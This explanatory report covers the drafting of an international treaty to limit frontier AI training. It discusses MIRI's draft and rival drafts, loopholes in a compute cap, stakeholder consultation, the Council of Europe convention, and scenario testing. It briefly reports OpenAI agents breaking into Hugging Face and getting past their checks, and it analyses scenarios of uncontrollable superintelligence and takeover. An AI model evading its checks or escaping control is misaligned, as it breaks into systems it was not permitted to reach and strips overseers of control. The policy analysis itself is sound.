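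Most researchers would prefer the newer wording, but it is harder to apply. The old text covered almost every paper on training, so there was little to argue about. Under the new one, somebody has to judge how large an experiment's effect will be before anyone runs it, and often nobody knows. A division of the technical body, with a representative from each party, would decide which experiments are covered.

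The precedents are weakest here. Since 1946, US law has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional. The drafters' other examples are mostly American laws and programmes, plus a voluntary agreement among biologists in 1975, and none is a treaty that bans a field of research.

Checking would be intrusive. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. The drafters think this may be feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop a different kind of AI, and the drafters accept that such a group would be hard to find. Aaron Scher of MIRI also acknowledged, in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop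 the Development of Superintelligence?*, that inspectors may struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

The drafters concede other drawbacks. They say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that the halt might last for decades. They also accept that a government could abuse its control over chips and researchers, though they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

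They also chose to leave existing chips in use, which shortens the breakout time, the time a violator needs to reach the forbidden capability after starting to cheat. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. But people would also lose AI services they now use safely.

In August 2025 the drafters judged that existing models could not do much to speed up AI research, so they concentrated on limiting training. If models can do such research, the agreement would also have to control what people use them for, which would take far more invasive checks. Companies have since released much more capable models, so the drafters' assumption needs checking before anyone uses the text.

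MIRI does not expect governments to accept all this at once. It describes a path that starts with a joint US-Chinese promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each country begins to track its own chips. The next steps are secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs, then negotiated limits and joint tests of verification. The agreement itself would take effect only after these steps. The dialogue and incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 would fit early in this path. One drawback of going slowly is that chips keep spreading and algorithms keep improving in the meantime.

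### Other drafts

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a cap before MIRI's draft, in their 2023 Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which Wasil presented in the post *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The treaty would ban the development of AI above a set amount of computing. It also provides for emergency plans, protection for whistleblowers and a commitment to avoid an arms race. But it leaves the enforcement agency to later negotiations, and Wasil asked for follow-up work to describe the compute limits in more detail.

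The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, also from 2023, combined compute limits with a joint laboratory for safety research, so states would gain something by joining. In MIRI's draft, the main benefit of joining is that members may keep and buy AI chips.

The conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, is milder than MIRI's draft. Crossing its threshold leads to audits and perhaps a pause ordered by AI safety institutes, whereas crossing 10²⁴ FLOP under MIRI's draft is itself a violation. Existential Risk Observatory first published the idea in *Time* in 2024, according to its *new ai safety treaty paper out*.

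Governments that doubt the danger should find a conditional treaty easier to accept, because development continues unless the evidence points to danger. But such a treaty depends heavily on the institutes, which cannot yet measure the risk well. It would need a rule for when the American institute clears a model and the British one wants to stop it. A pause might also come too late, since developers could keep going until the auditors found something alarming. MIRI set its limit low to avoid that.

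The newest proposal comes from law professors Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly, who argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

In the usual picture of an arms race, each side does better by pushing ahead, whatever the other does. But if the winner might lose control of its own AI, each side may prefer joint restraint to victory, and the main obstacle is then the fear that the other will cheat. A treaty with good verification can reduce that fear, but it helps much less if either government still believes it can win safely.

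Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* applies this to how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. They argue that governments can constrain both in ways that others can verify, report on and independently audit. Rules on deployment could cover dangers that a cap on training misses, such as a company giving an existing model control of sensitive systems.

| Draft | Aim | Trigger | Limit | Institution | Authors and advisers |
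|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | Avert an AI catastrophe | Training compute | Ban above a cap | Agency left to later talks | Two authors, who invited follow-up work |
| Conditional treaty, 2025 | Pause AI if the risk becomes unacceptable | Training compute, then audit results | Pause when the institutes order one | Network of AI safety institutes | Three authors and six named advisers, including Villalobos and Maas |
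| MIRI, 2025 | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe to build | Training compute, chip clusters and research topics | Approval above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | US-Chinese council and a technical body | MIRI staff, with comments from colleagues and other AI researchers |
| Martin and Kelly, 2026 | Mutual restraint by the United States and China | Frontier development and deployment | Constraints that outsiders can audit | Independent auditors | Two law professors |

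The two groups that published in 2025 thank individual researchers and policy specialists by name, but no government or AI company.

### Drafting a training limit

On its page for *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, the Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for the way a proxy such as a compute threshold can stop working because of careless drafting or unforeseen technology. Drafters can catch many of the careless mistakes at their desks by looking for ways to evade their own text.

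Suppose they begin with this article: "No Party shall permit a training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP."

A company could train a model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP, then start a second run from the saved copy with another 6 × 10²³. The finished model would have had 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, but neither run would have broken the per-run limit. A treaty can close this loophole by counting all the operations used to set a model's parameters, including those used to train any earlier model it started from.

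MIRI's text prevents this trick because the later run would count as post-training and exceed the separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. But its definitions don't add successive runs together. A developer could request ten post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each, and the inspectors would have to notice the pattern and refuse. A hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP would add up to the same total without needing anyone's approval.

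Counting by model creates a new problem for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. A hospital might fine-tune an existing model of 400 billion parameters on four million tokens of medical text. This would take only about 10¹⁹ FLOP (6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10⁶), but the model's original training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the treaty existed. The total would be far above the limit, so the hospital would break international law. If the drafters exempted older models, companies could go on training them without limit.

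A separate allowance solves this by limiting each version of an older model to 10²³ FLOP of further training in total. The limit applies to each version because many people fine-tune the same popular models. If it applied to all versions combined, ten thousand hospitals would use up the allowance, and the next hospital to fine-tune the model would violate the treaty.

Developers could also get around the limit by distributing training across countries. If data centres in four countries each contribute 3 × 10²³ FLOP to one model, the total exceeds the limit, but each government can say it permitted only 3 × 10²³. The article therefore has to count operations wherever they take place and make each party answerable for anyone under its jurisdiction who takes part. MIRI's draft does this for research, so a company cannot escape the restrictions by hiring someone in another country to operate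 chips in a third.

The same method could work with clusters too small to require registration. If 24 clusters of 16 H100s trained one model together without losing any speed, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. MIRI's definition treats chips that are networked to work together as a single cluster, so the rules would cover them.

The article also needs two smaller changes. A ban on "permitting" the training would excuse a government that never checked for it, so the article should require parties to prevent it. It should also say how to count FLOP, because chips run faster with less precise numbers and a developer might claim that an 8-bit operation counts as only half a 16-bit one. MIRI's draft counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

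With these repairs, the article might read:

1. No Party shall train an AI model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Each Party shall prohibit and prevent such training by anyone under its jurisdiction.
2. A model's total includes every operation used to set or change its parameters, and every operation used in the same way on any earlier model from which it took parameters.
3. If a model exceeded the limit before this treaty entered into force, no version of it shall receive more than 10²³ FLOP of further training in total.
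4. Operations count wherever they take place. Each Party is responsible for any person under its jurisdiction who knowingly supplies chips, staff or money for prohibited training.
5. Parties shall count either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

A company could still get around this by having a large older model write millions of worked examples and then training a small new model on them. The new model would benefit from the older one's 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training without taking any of its parameters, so paragraph 2 would not count that training. If the drafters counted the training behind every AI-written text, almost any model trained on recent web pages would break the limit. They could count only data that a developer generates for training, but an inspector who sees a model writing text cannot easily tell what it is for. The rule on generated data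 probably belongs in a technical annex that the parties can revise as training methods change.

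## Involving states and other stakeholders

The repaired article on training closes several loopholes, but a drafter could write it without speaking to anyone who would have to obey it, and even one such conversation might change it. According to GCSP, South Korea's AI law and a Chinese technical framework both set the threshold for advanced systems at around 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the article's limit. Officials in Seoul or Beijing would want to know why the treaty bans models that their own rules treat as ordinary.

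### Who is needed, and for what

Consultation can give drafters information, consent and legitimacy. Information means the facts drafters need to write a workable treaty, such as how companies count training operations. Consent means agreement to be bound by the treaty, which only states can give. Legitimacy means that people who did not write the treaty have reason to accept it as fair.

A text can have any one of these without the others. An engineer may explain how a company could hide a training run, but her advice doesn't bind any government. The United States and China could consent to a treaty between themselves, but other countries might see no reason to help enforce it.

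| Group | Needed mainly for | A question to put to them |
|---|---|---|
| States with frontier developers, chiefly the United States and China | Consent | What would your legislature refuse to ratify? |
| States that supply chips or chip-making machines, such as South Korea and the Netherlands | Consent to trade controls | Which exports would you stop, and who would pay for the lost sales? |
| States without frontier AI | Legitimacy, and consent to rules for their markets and data centres | What access to AI would make the limits worth accepting? |
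| AI companies | Information | How would a competitor get around this article? |
| Scientists | Information | What discovery would make training compute a bad measure of danger? |
| Civil society organisations | Legitimacy, and information about harms | Whom does the draft leave unprotected? |
| The public | Legitimacy | How much risk would you accept, and in return for what? |

A treaty doesn't need companies' signatures, but companies know things about frontier AI that governments don't. David Edelman, a former US official, points out that AI came from private companies and universities, so states have no monopoly on it as they do on nuclear weapons (Hass and Edelman, 2026, in *From Geneva*). He adds that "intergovernmental", in UN usage, generally means that companies and civil society are not invited. Drafters who work that way lose information they cannot easily get elsewhere, though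 they can ask companies for it without giving them a vote.

### The Council of Europe negotiation

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the main real example of states negotiating an AI treaty with other stakeholders involved. GPPi reconstructed the negotiations from documents and seven interviews. Only one interviewee came from civil society and one from the private sector, so its account of people's motives relies heavily on officials.

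All 46 member states took part and could vote. The European Union and eleven observer states also joined the negotiations. According to Irish Tech News, the observers were Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Companies including Meta, Microsoft and IBM sent representatives. China, India and Russia were absent, and few developing countries took part. The United States could not vote, but it and the European Commission dominated the talks.

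Outsiders had fairly good access at first. From 2019 to 2021, the preparatory committee let them speak, submit papers and join working groups. In spring 2021 it also ran a consultation that drew 260 responses. A binding treaty had broad support, but respondents disagreed about whether it should regulate companies directly and how strong its monitoring and enforcement should be.

Observers had less access once the successor committee began to write the treaty, because governments set up a drafting group for states only. Observers kept their seats in the plenary meetings, but the group's documents were confidential, so organisations could not show them to their members for comment. Officials said that a closed group would work faster and that leaks had made frank discussion difficult. The Commission had favoured open drafting but gave way when the United States, Britain and some EU members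 pressed for confidentiality. GPPi notes that the committee's terms of reference called for meaningful participation by civil society.

The hardest dispute was over private companies. The United States wanted an opt-in model, in which the convention would cover public authorities and their contractors, and each state would choose whether to extend it to other companies. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and American negotiators felt they could promise only what existing law allowed. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the American position. The EU wanted an opt-out model, in which the convention would cover companies unless a state exempted them. Its own AI Act already regulated companies, so this would have added little burden. Civil society groups argued that companies should be covered because most of the risks come from the private sector.

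The opt-in side largely won. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. It must also address the risks from other companies, but it may choose how and must declare its choice. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* contains the first declarations. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies, while Ukraine will take unspecified "other appropriate measures". Companies in Norway and Ukraine could therefore face quite different duties under the same treaty.

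The two sides' roles were reversed on national security. The United States wanted the convention to cover it, partly so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on how their security services use AI. EU members regard national security as a matter for each state and had just excluded it from the AI Act, so the Commission had no mandate to negotiate on it. The final text excludes national security, but civil society obtained a phrase stating the understanding that states conduct national security activities in line with international law, including human rights law.

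Civil society groups also won a requirement in Article 16 to assess AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They added language on environmental assessments to the explanatory report. They failed to get firm rules on research and development, which governments feared would stifle innovation.

The negotiators accepted a weaker text mainly to attract more states, so who has signed is a fair test of whether that compromise worked. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 members, and 15 of the Council of Europe's other 19 members have signed, most recently Albania in June 2026. Of the eleven non-members that negotiated, only Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed. Any country may join, but so far only participants in the talks have signed.

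Ratification has gone much worse, and the EU is still the only party to have ratified. GPPi considers it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under the Trump administration. The other states gave up automatic coverage of companies to win an American signature that may never lead to ratification. Drafters of a model text could guard against this by time-limiting such concessions. For example, the opt-in rule could lapse after five years unless the states that asked for it had ratified.

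### A consultation, step by step

Suppose a think tank wants to consult on the article that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It has no official mandate, so it can set its own rules and include outsiders in the drafting from the start.

The team first maps interests by writing down what each group wants, what it can provide or withhold, and what it will probably refuse. GCSP offers a rough starting point. It finds that Europe writes demanding rules, often sacrificing speed, while India and many poorer countries care most about who gets access to frontier models and on what terms. It also finds that the major powers share four fears: AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. A team with this map might discuss biological weapons first and leave limits on research for later. But a map based only on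 desk research mostly reflects what governments say in public, and it tends to leave out countries that nobody on the team knows well.

The next step is an elements paper, which lists the possible parts of the treaty and the options for each. Here, the options would include basing the limit on compute, on tests of what a model can do, or on both, and setting any compute limit nearer 10²⁴ or 10²⁶. A good elements paper states disagreements openly, even when a vague phrase would make the paper easier for everyone to support, and drafters use it to ask each side what would change its mind. The Council of Europe's consultation had exposed the split over companies by 2021, but that split still became one of the most contentious issues in the negotiations.

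Confidential interviews can then uncover the reasons behind official positions. Such interviews could have revealed two facts that shaped the convention. An American official could have explained in 2022 that the administration had no authority from Congress to regulate companies' use of AI, and an EU official could have said that Brussels would reject anything that conflicted with the AI Act.

Companies can also capture the process most easily through interviews, because only a few firms know how frontier training works and nobody else hears what they say. If a developer claims that a limit below 10²⁶ FLOP would end useful medical AI, the team should ask a competitor and an independent scientist whether this is true, without revealing who made the claim. The team should also refuse money from any company it interviews.

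If AI developers don't object to a draft treaty meant to restrain them, it probably wouldn't do so. In the European talks, company representatives said little once they saw that the treaty would create no new direct duties for them, and far fewer attended after the draft of July 2023.

The team now writes a first draft, with alternatives in brackets where interviewees disagreed: "No Party shall train an AI model with more than [10²⁴] [10²⁶] FLOP in total." Whoever writes this draft has a lot of power, because later readers mostly edit the existing text and seldom ask what is missing. The drafting group should therefore include someone from a chip-supplying state and someone from a country without frontier AI, as well as lawyers and engineers.

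When the draft is public, anyone can send written comments, but this step easily becomes token participation. In the European negotiation, observers received drafts but had little time to respond properly, and civil society groups often repeated their comments aloud in plenary to make sure somebody acknowledged them. With a two-week deadline, only organisations with lawyers on staff can reply, so two or three months would be fairer. The team should sort the comments by argument rather than count them, because one campaign can send a thousand identical letters.

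Regional workshops reach governments that are unlikely to write comments, such as those with two officials covering all technology policy. The workshops have to take place while the text can still change. The Council of Europe's human rights director discussed the convention with the African Union in November 2024, six months after its adoption, when African governments could still join it but could no longer change it.

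Some states will refuse to attend the same meeting. China, for example, would object to a meeting that seated Taiwanese officials as a government delegation, even though tracking chips under a treaty requires Taiwan's cooperation. The team can invite experts in a private capacity, or hold two workshops on the same draft and carry questions between them. With separate workshops, each side depends on the team's account of the other, so both should receive the same written questions and the same summary of the answers.

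The last step is to publish a record of changes that lists each substantial comment, what the team changed in response and, where it changed nothing, why. Commenters can then see whether the team took their objections seriously, and governments that read the text later can see which compromises it already contains. The record must not identify people who spoke in confidence. Describing someone as "an official from a country that makes lithography machines", for example, would point strongly to the Dutch government, so the description has to be broader.

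### Talks between rivals

Track II dialogues, in which experts and former officials from rival states meet unofficially, offer another way around the difficulty of putting rival states in the same room. Hass and Edelman, who take part in one between Americans and Chinese, say it rests on mutual interest, not trust. Participants can try out an idea without making an official offer, and their governments can deny any connection with it. Participants can also spend far longer on a problem than serving officials can.

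The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The two teams met regularly in neutral countries, with money from two private foundations, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). Each side also compiled a list of AI terms so that the other would know exactly what it meant. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American list. Treaty drafters could do the same with words such as "control" or "training" before they argue about limits.

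The participants do not have to agree on a common text, because a drafter learns more from signed objections than from a vague joint statement. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes ways to decide which military AI risks to tackle first, and an American colleague, Colin Kahl, and a Chinese colleague, Sun Chenghao, reply under their own names. Kahl warns that outsiders can hardly tell which drones or satellites contain AI, and that the openness needed to check could expose military secrets. Sun objects that "human control" often means little more than formal approval.

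The same format explains why the dialogue's September 2026 publication, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, presents separate perspectives rather than a jointly agreed framework. Sisson wrote the American perspective and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote the Chinese one. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, describes their proposals. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents.

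Both authors would therefore stop AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and a drafter could turn that into a narrow treaty article. Despite the headline, none of the report's proposals would limit the training of models or provide for inspections, and neither government has publicly endorsed them. One weakness of the hotline is that China may not answer it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls during the "spy balloon" incident of 2023. She says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days.

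Track II talks can produce an agreed text. In October 2025, a different group met in Beijing for four days of off-the-record talks and issued the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). This was the dialogue's eighth round, which suggests that such groups may need many rounds before they can write a joint text.

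It is much harder to tell whether any of this changes policy. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* cites a count of twelve Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the presidents' September summit still ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line just beforehand. That line resembles Jiang's hotline, but the two leaders had agreed to resume official talks on AI months before Jiang's proposal came out. Track II talks are safe for governments because they are deniable, but this deniability also hides any influence the talks have.

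Official talks can fail without preparation. The US and Chinese governments held one AI meeting under President Biden, in Geneva in 2024, and Hass calls it "shambolic" because the sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advise each country to send both senior officials and technical experts. They would limit the talks to a modest exchange of technical practices and avoid anything like an arms control deal. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that US-Chinese dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. A team with a model treaty would therefore do better to bring one article to such a meeting, perhaps the one on reporting incidents, than all fifteen.

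### Assemblies of citizens and of states

Track II talks add little legitimacy because they involve a few specialists from two countries. A citizens' assembly is meant to provide that legitimacy. Organisers choose ordinary people by lottery so that the group resembles the population. Members hear from experts on different sides, deliberate over several weekends and make recommendations.

In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended relaxing the country's constitutional ban on abortion, an issue politicians had long avoided. Two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the following year. In 2021, a Global Assembly of 100 people, drawn by lottery from around the world, debated the climate crisis and sent a declaration to the UN summit in Glasgow. The assembly showed that a worldwide lottery is possible, but governments had no duty to respond to its declaration.

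The case for a randomly chosen assembly on AI is strongest for questions about values. Under the CIGI proposal, a political council would decide how much risk the world should accept. One such question is whether people would accept a one in 10,000 chance per year that a model causes a catastrophe in return for new medicines. Scientists have no special authority on this, and companies and governments racing to build such models have an interest in the answer. A randomly chosen group is harder to dismiss as self-interested. An assembly would be much less useful for technical questions, such as how to count 8-bit operations.

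A constituent assembly has the bigger job of writing the founding text itself. The classic example is the Philadelphia convention of 1787. Under the existing rules, any one of the thirteen American states could block an amendment. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine states had ratified it, and only among the states that had done so. An assembly of states could likewise draft an AI treaty by majority vote, so that no single government could hold up the text.

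However, it could not make the outvoted governments join. The United States and China would have little reason to accept a text written over their objections. Even within one country, public support may not be enough. In 2011 a council of 25 Icelanders drafted a new constitution and took suggestions from the public online. Two-thirds of voters backed the draft in an advisory referendum in 2012, but parliament, whose approval it needed to become law, never adopted it.

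### Does participation slow or weaken a treaty?

Officials in the European negotiation defended the states-only drafting group as faster, but the timetable only partly supports them. The committee first met in April 2022, but the Commission deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave it a mandate that November. Serious negotiation began only in the spring of 2023, and the text was ready by March 2024. About half of the two years had therefore passed before serious negotiation began, and civil society did not cause that delay. The closed group may well have saved time in the second year, since leaks had been complicating the talks, but nobody can say how much without a comparable open negotiation.

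The 1997 treaty banning landmines suggests that states can negotiate a treaty quickly with campaigners involved. Campaigners took part throughout, and governments went from a first call for a ban treaty to signature in about fourteen months. But the United States, Russia and China did not join, and their absence would be far more serious for an AI treaty.

Whether broader participation weakens a treaty depends on who joins the talks. The European convention became weaker because negotiators wanted more states to sign. Civil society groups pushed for a stronger text and won some modest additions. Companies did little harm to the convention, but it required almost nothing of them, so this is poor evidence of how they would treat a safety treaty. A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would threaten the main business of several of the world's richest firms, and they would fight it much harder.

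Drafters of a model treaty can avoid part of this trade-off because they don't need to win a vote. They can keep the strict version of an article, print the weaker alternative beside it, and note which kind of state asked for the change and why. Negotiators who later choose the weaker wording will then know which kind of state it is meant to persuade to sign.

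## Building scenarios for the test

When a strict article is printed beside its weaker alternative, negotiators know who asked for each, but not which would still work if a rival power cheated or someone found a much cheaper way to train AI. Drafters need scenarios to test this. Scenarios are descriptions of possible futures that help people examine a decision, even when those futures are unlikely.

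### From clauses to scenarios

A team could list hundreds of uncertainties about AI, including chip prices, elections, wars and progress in robotics. Most of them make no difference to a given article. The team can find the ones that do by asking what has to be true for the article to work. For the ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, four questions matter:

- Can somebody train a dangerous model with less computing than that?
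- Can people reliably control the most capable models?
- Has the leading AI power that likes the treaty least joined it?
- Is that power secretly breaking it?

If each of the four questions has a yes or no answer, there are 16 combinations. Four are impossible, because a government cannot break a treaty it never joined. The remaining twelve are too many to work through in detail, so the team picks a few in which the article would fail for different reasons.

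For example, every party might comply while a new training method lets developers build dangerous models without exceeding the limit. Or the reluctant power might join and hide a data centre, which would test the inspections. If it stays out, the team learns whether the other parties would keep accepting limits that their rival ignores.

The set should also include a mild future, which is easy to forget when looking for disasters. If all countries comply and people learn to control very capable models, the ban blocks useful AI for no good reason. The team has to check how countries could loosen the ban under the treaty. MIRI's articles, for example, set no condition for loosening it.

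### The Ottawa workshop

CIGI used much the same method in a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. It co-hosted the workshop with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. The results appear in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026) by Cass-Beggs and da Mota.

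The workshop examined national security policy and did not test a treaty text. The report cites CIGI's framework convention as an example of the binding agreement that leading AI powers would probably need to prevent an uncontrollable superintelligence.

The organisers combined three variables. The first was how far AI would advance by 2030, with five paths: a stall, a plateau, continued fast progress, acceleration to artificial general intelligence (AGI, which roughly matches people at most or all mental tasks), and exponential growth to artificial superintelligence (ASI, which far exceeds people at those tasks). The second was whether people could reliably control AI. The third was whether the frontier had many developers, a few close rivals or a single leader. The organisers drew five scenarios from the 30 possible combinations (5 × 2 × 3).

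| Scenario for 2030 | Assumptions | Main danger | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI only slightly better than in 2026 and easier to control; many developers | Misuse, for example by criminals and terrorists | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | AI just short of AGI and mostly controllable; many developers | Economic upheaval, and people gradually losing their say in decisions | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
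| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War between the powers that own them | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligences that nobody can control | The end of humanity, or of its power over its own future | Cooperate internationally to stop anyone from building one |

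The organisers favoured extreme futures because such futures are harder to handle and people usually neglect them. They treated the plateau and fast progress as one case, since people living through a plateau could not be sure that a breakthrough wouldn't end it. They left out AGI because they expected it to lead almost at once to superintelligence, as its developer could run many copies at high speed. They included controllable superintelligence, which they think highly unlikely by 2030, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

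For the stall and for fast progress, they chose only futures in which people can control AI. They reasoned that weaker systems are easier to control, and that people adopt reliable systems more widely, which creates more opportunities for misuse. A treaty drafter should question this choice, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got past the checks on them without being superintelligent. The Precarious Precipice allows for some loss of control over AI agents, but none of the five scenarios is mainly about loss of control.

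The organisers also left out sudden gains in training efficiency, which they mention only as something readers might add. The omission is reasonable for a security workshop, but these gains may be the most important variable for a treaty that relies on a compute threshold.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota then sorted possible policies into two groups. "No regrets" policies, such as monitoring AI incidents, would help in most of the scenarios. "Necessary bets", such as the power to stop anyone from creating superintelligence, would prevent the worst outcome in a particular scenario. Governments would normally put the no-regrets policies first, but the report advises them to start on both, because bets left until they are needed might not be ready in time.

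### Other scenario sets

In 2024, Cass-Beggs and colleagues illustrated their safety protocol with only two scenarios. In one, AI advances slowly and researchers get better at controlling it, so governments handle most systems domestically and need common rules only for basic matters, such as protecting the most powerful models from theft. The joint laboratory has little or nothing to do, and nobody has to ban any model.

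In the other scenario, AI advances quickly and no one can reliably control it. Licensing authorities have to stop companies from building dangerous models and keep the necessary chips away from anyone outside the system. Only the joint laboratory may develop many of the most advanced models, and even it holds back from training the most powerful ones.

The two scenarios show that the same institutions could be relaxed or strict as conditions required. They are a weak test, though, because they leave out fast progress with good control, the condition behind both Hypercompetition and Hyperpower. They also assume that the institutions do their jobs and that governments let them.

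The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, built a much larger set. It started with 25 factors, kept nine that could change major decisions and were fairly independent of one another, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One was whether AI could speed up AI research at least threefold. Another was whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, had agreed on binding limits to AI development. The nine questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers.

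The team reduced this number by looking for pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. Ruling out one pair removes 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so a mistaken filter can discard many that matter. For example, the team ruled out an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments before AI can speed up research, because it assumed that neither government would give AI that much priority until then. But a government may race because it expects such a breakthrough, and a treaty drafter would want to keep these combinations, since the time before the breakthrough is probably the best time to negotiate.

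The team grouped what was left into about ten stories and revised them with comments from 20 outside experts. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the five resulting scenarios. Diplomacy is the most useful for treaty drafters because it has two endings. After a major AI incident slows development, either AI advances steadily under control or the pause gives way to renewed competition.

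The Centre also estimated the largest training run in each year of each scenario, starting from 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. Scenarios need estimates like these to test a treaty with a numerical limit. However, the Centre warns that AI capabilities may differ considerably between two futures with similar training runs, which is where a compute threshold can fail.

A single detailed story can also help. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the American research group AI Futures Project, describes a future in which governments reach an agreement. The group calls this future Plan A and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

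In the story described in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause all new training while people keep using existing models. Most other countries soon join. Research restarts in 2030, almost all of it open to view, and AI reaches the level of top human experts by 2035. Governments then hold it there for about five years while researchers work on alignment. The move to superintelligence begins in 2040, about ten years after superintelligence would have arrived without the deal.

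Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor, explains the story's one unusual rule. The American government makes only good choices, while other governments follow their own interests and try to thwart it when that benefits them.

The authors chose this format because they think most AI policy proposals turn out to be unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. A treaty team could write such a story for its own draft and see which steps are missing. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, gave the example of an agreement that collapses after some years, so that the race resumes with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. Plan A therefore calls for destroying the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down. Anyone testing a draft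 AI treaty should likewise ask what would happen if it collapsed in its sixth year.

A scenario in which the treaty succeeds cannot replace a stress test. This one assumes that the American government stays interested, but a loss of interest is one of the most likely ways for such a treaty to fail. Its authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

### Four risk tiers in five futures

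The workshop's scenarios are described in enough detail to test CIGI's safety protocol against them, although the workshop did not do so. The protocol leaves negligible risks to national governments, requires licences for manageable ones, reserves tolerable ones for the joint laboratory and bans unacceptable ones.

In the AI Stall scenario, most systems would fall in the lowest tier. International regulation would rely on licensing, because AI has helped attackers cause serious harm through cyberattacks and bioterrorism. But many models are open, and anyone with a phone and an internet connection can afford to use AI. The protocol requires a licence from everyone who develops or uses a system in the licensing tier, which, read literally, could mean licensing billions of people. Regulators also could not take back a model that people had already downloaded.

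In the Precarious Precipice scenario, licensing would cover the systems in daily use, while the joint laboratory and the ban would keep companies from taking the last step to AGI. Deciding which tier a new model belongs in would be hard, because experts disagree about whether progress is slowing or about to accelerate sharply. The protocol requires regulators to rely on the most cautious reasonable estimates, which could put every new frontier model in the laboratory or under the ban.

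None of the four tiers covers the slower danger in this future, which is that companies and governments hand so many decisions to AI that people lose their influence. This happens even though each system is safe enough to get its licence. Assessments under the protocol cover one system at a time, and nobody assesses the systems' combined effect. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest joint limits on the overall level of automation if they become necessary, which would need a different kind of rule.

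Hypercompetition cannot happen if every country joins the protocol and obeys it, because only the joint laboratory could build a controllable superintelligence. A tester therefore has to decide how the treaty failed, for example because China or the United States never joined, or because one of them hid its project. The laboratory tier can help earlier, by removing the race between companies and countries, but no tier helps once two rivals have superintelligence. The council could still vote for sanctions, but the scenario assumes that anyone with a superintelligence is almost omnipotent over anyone without one.

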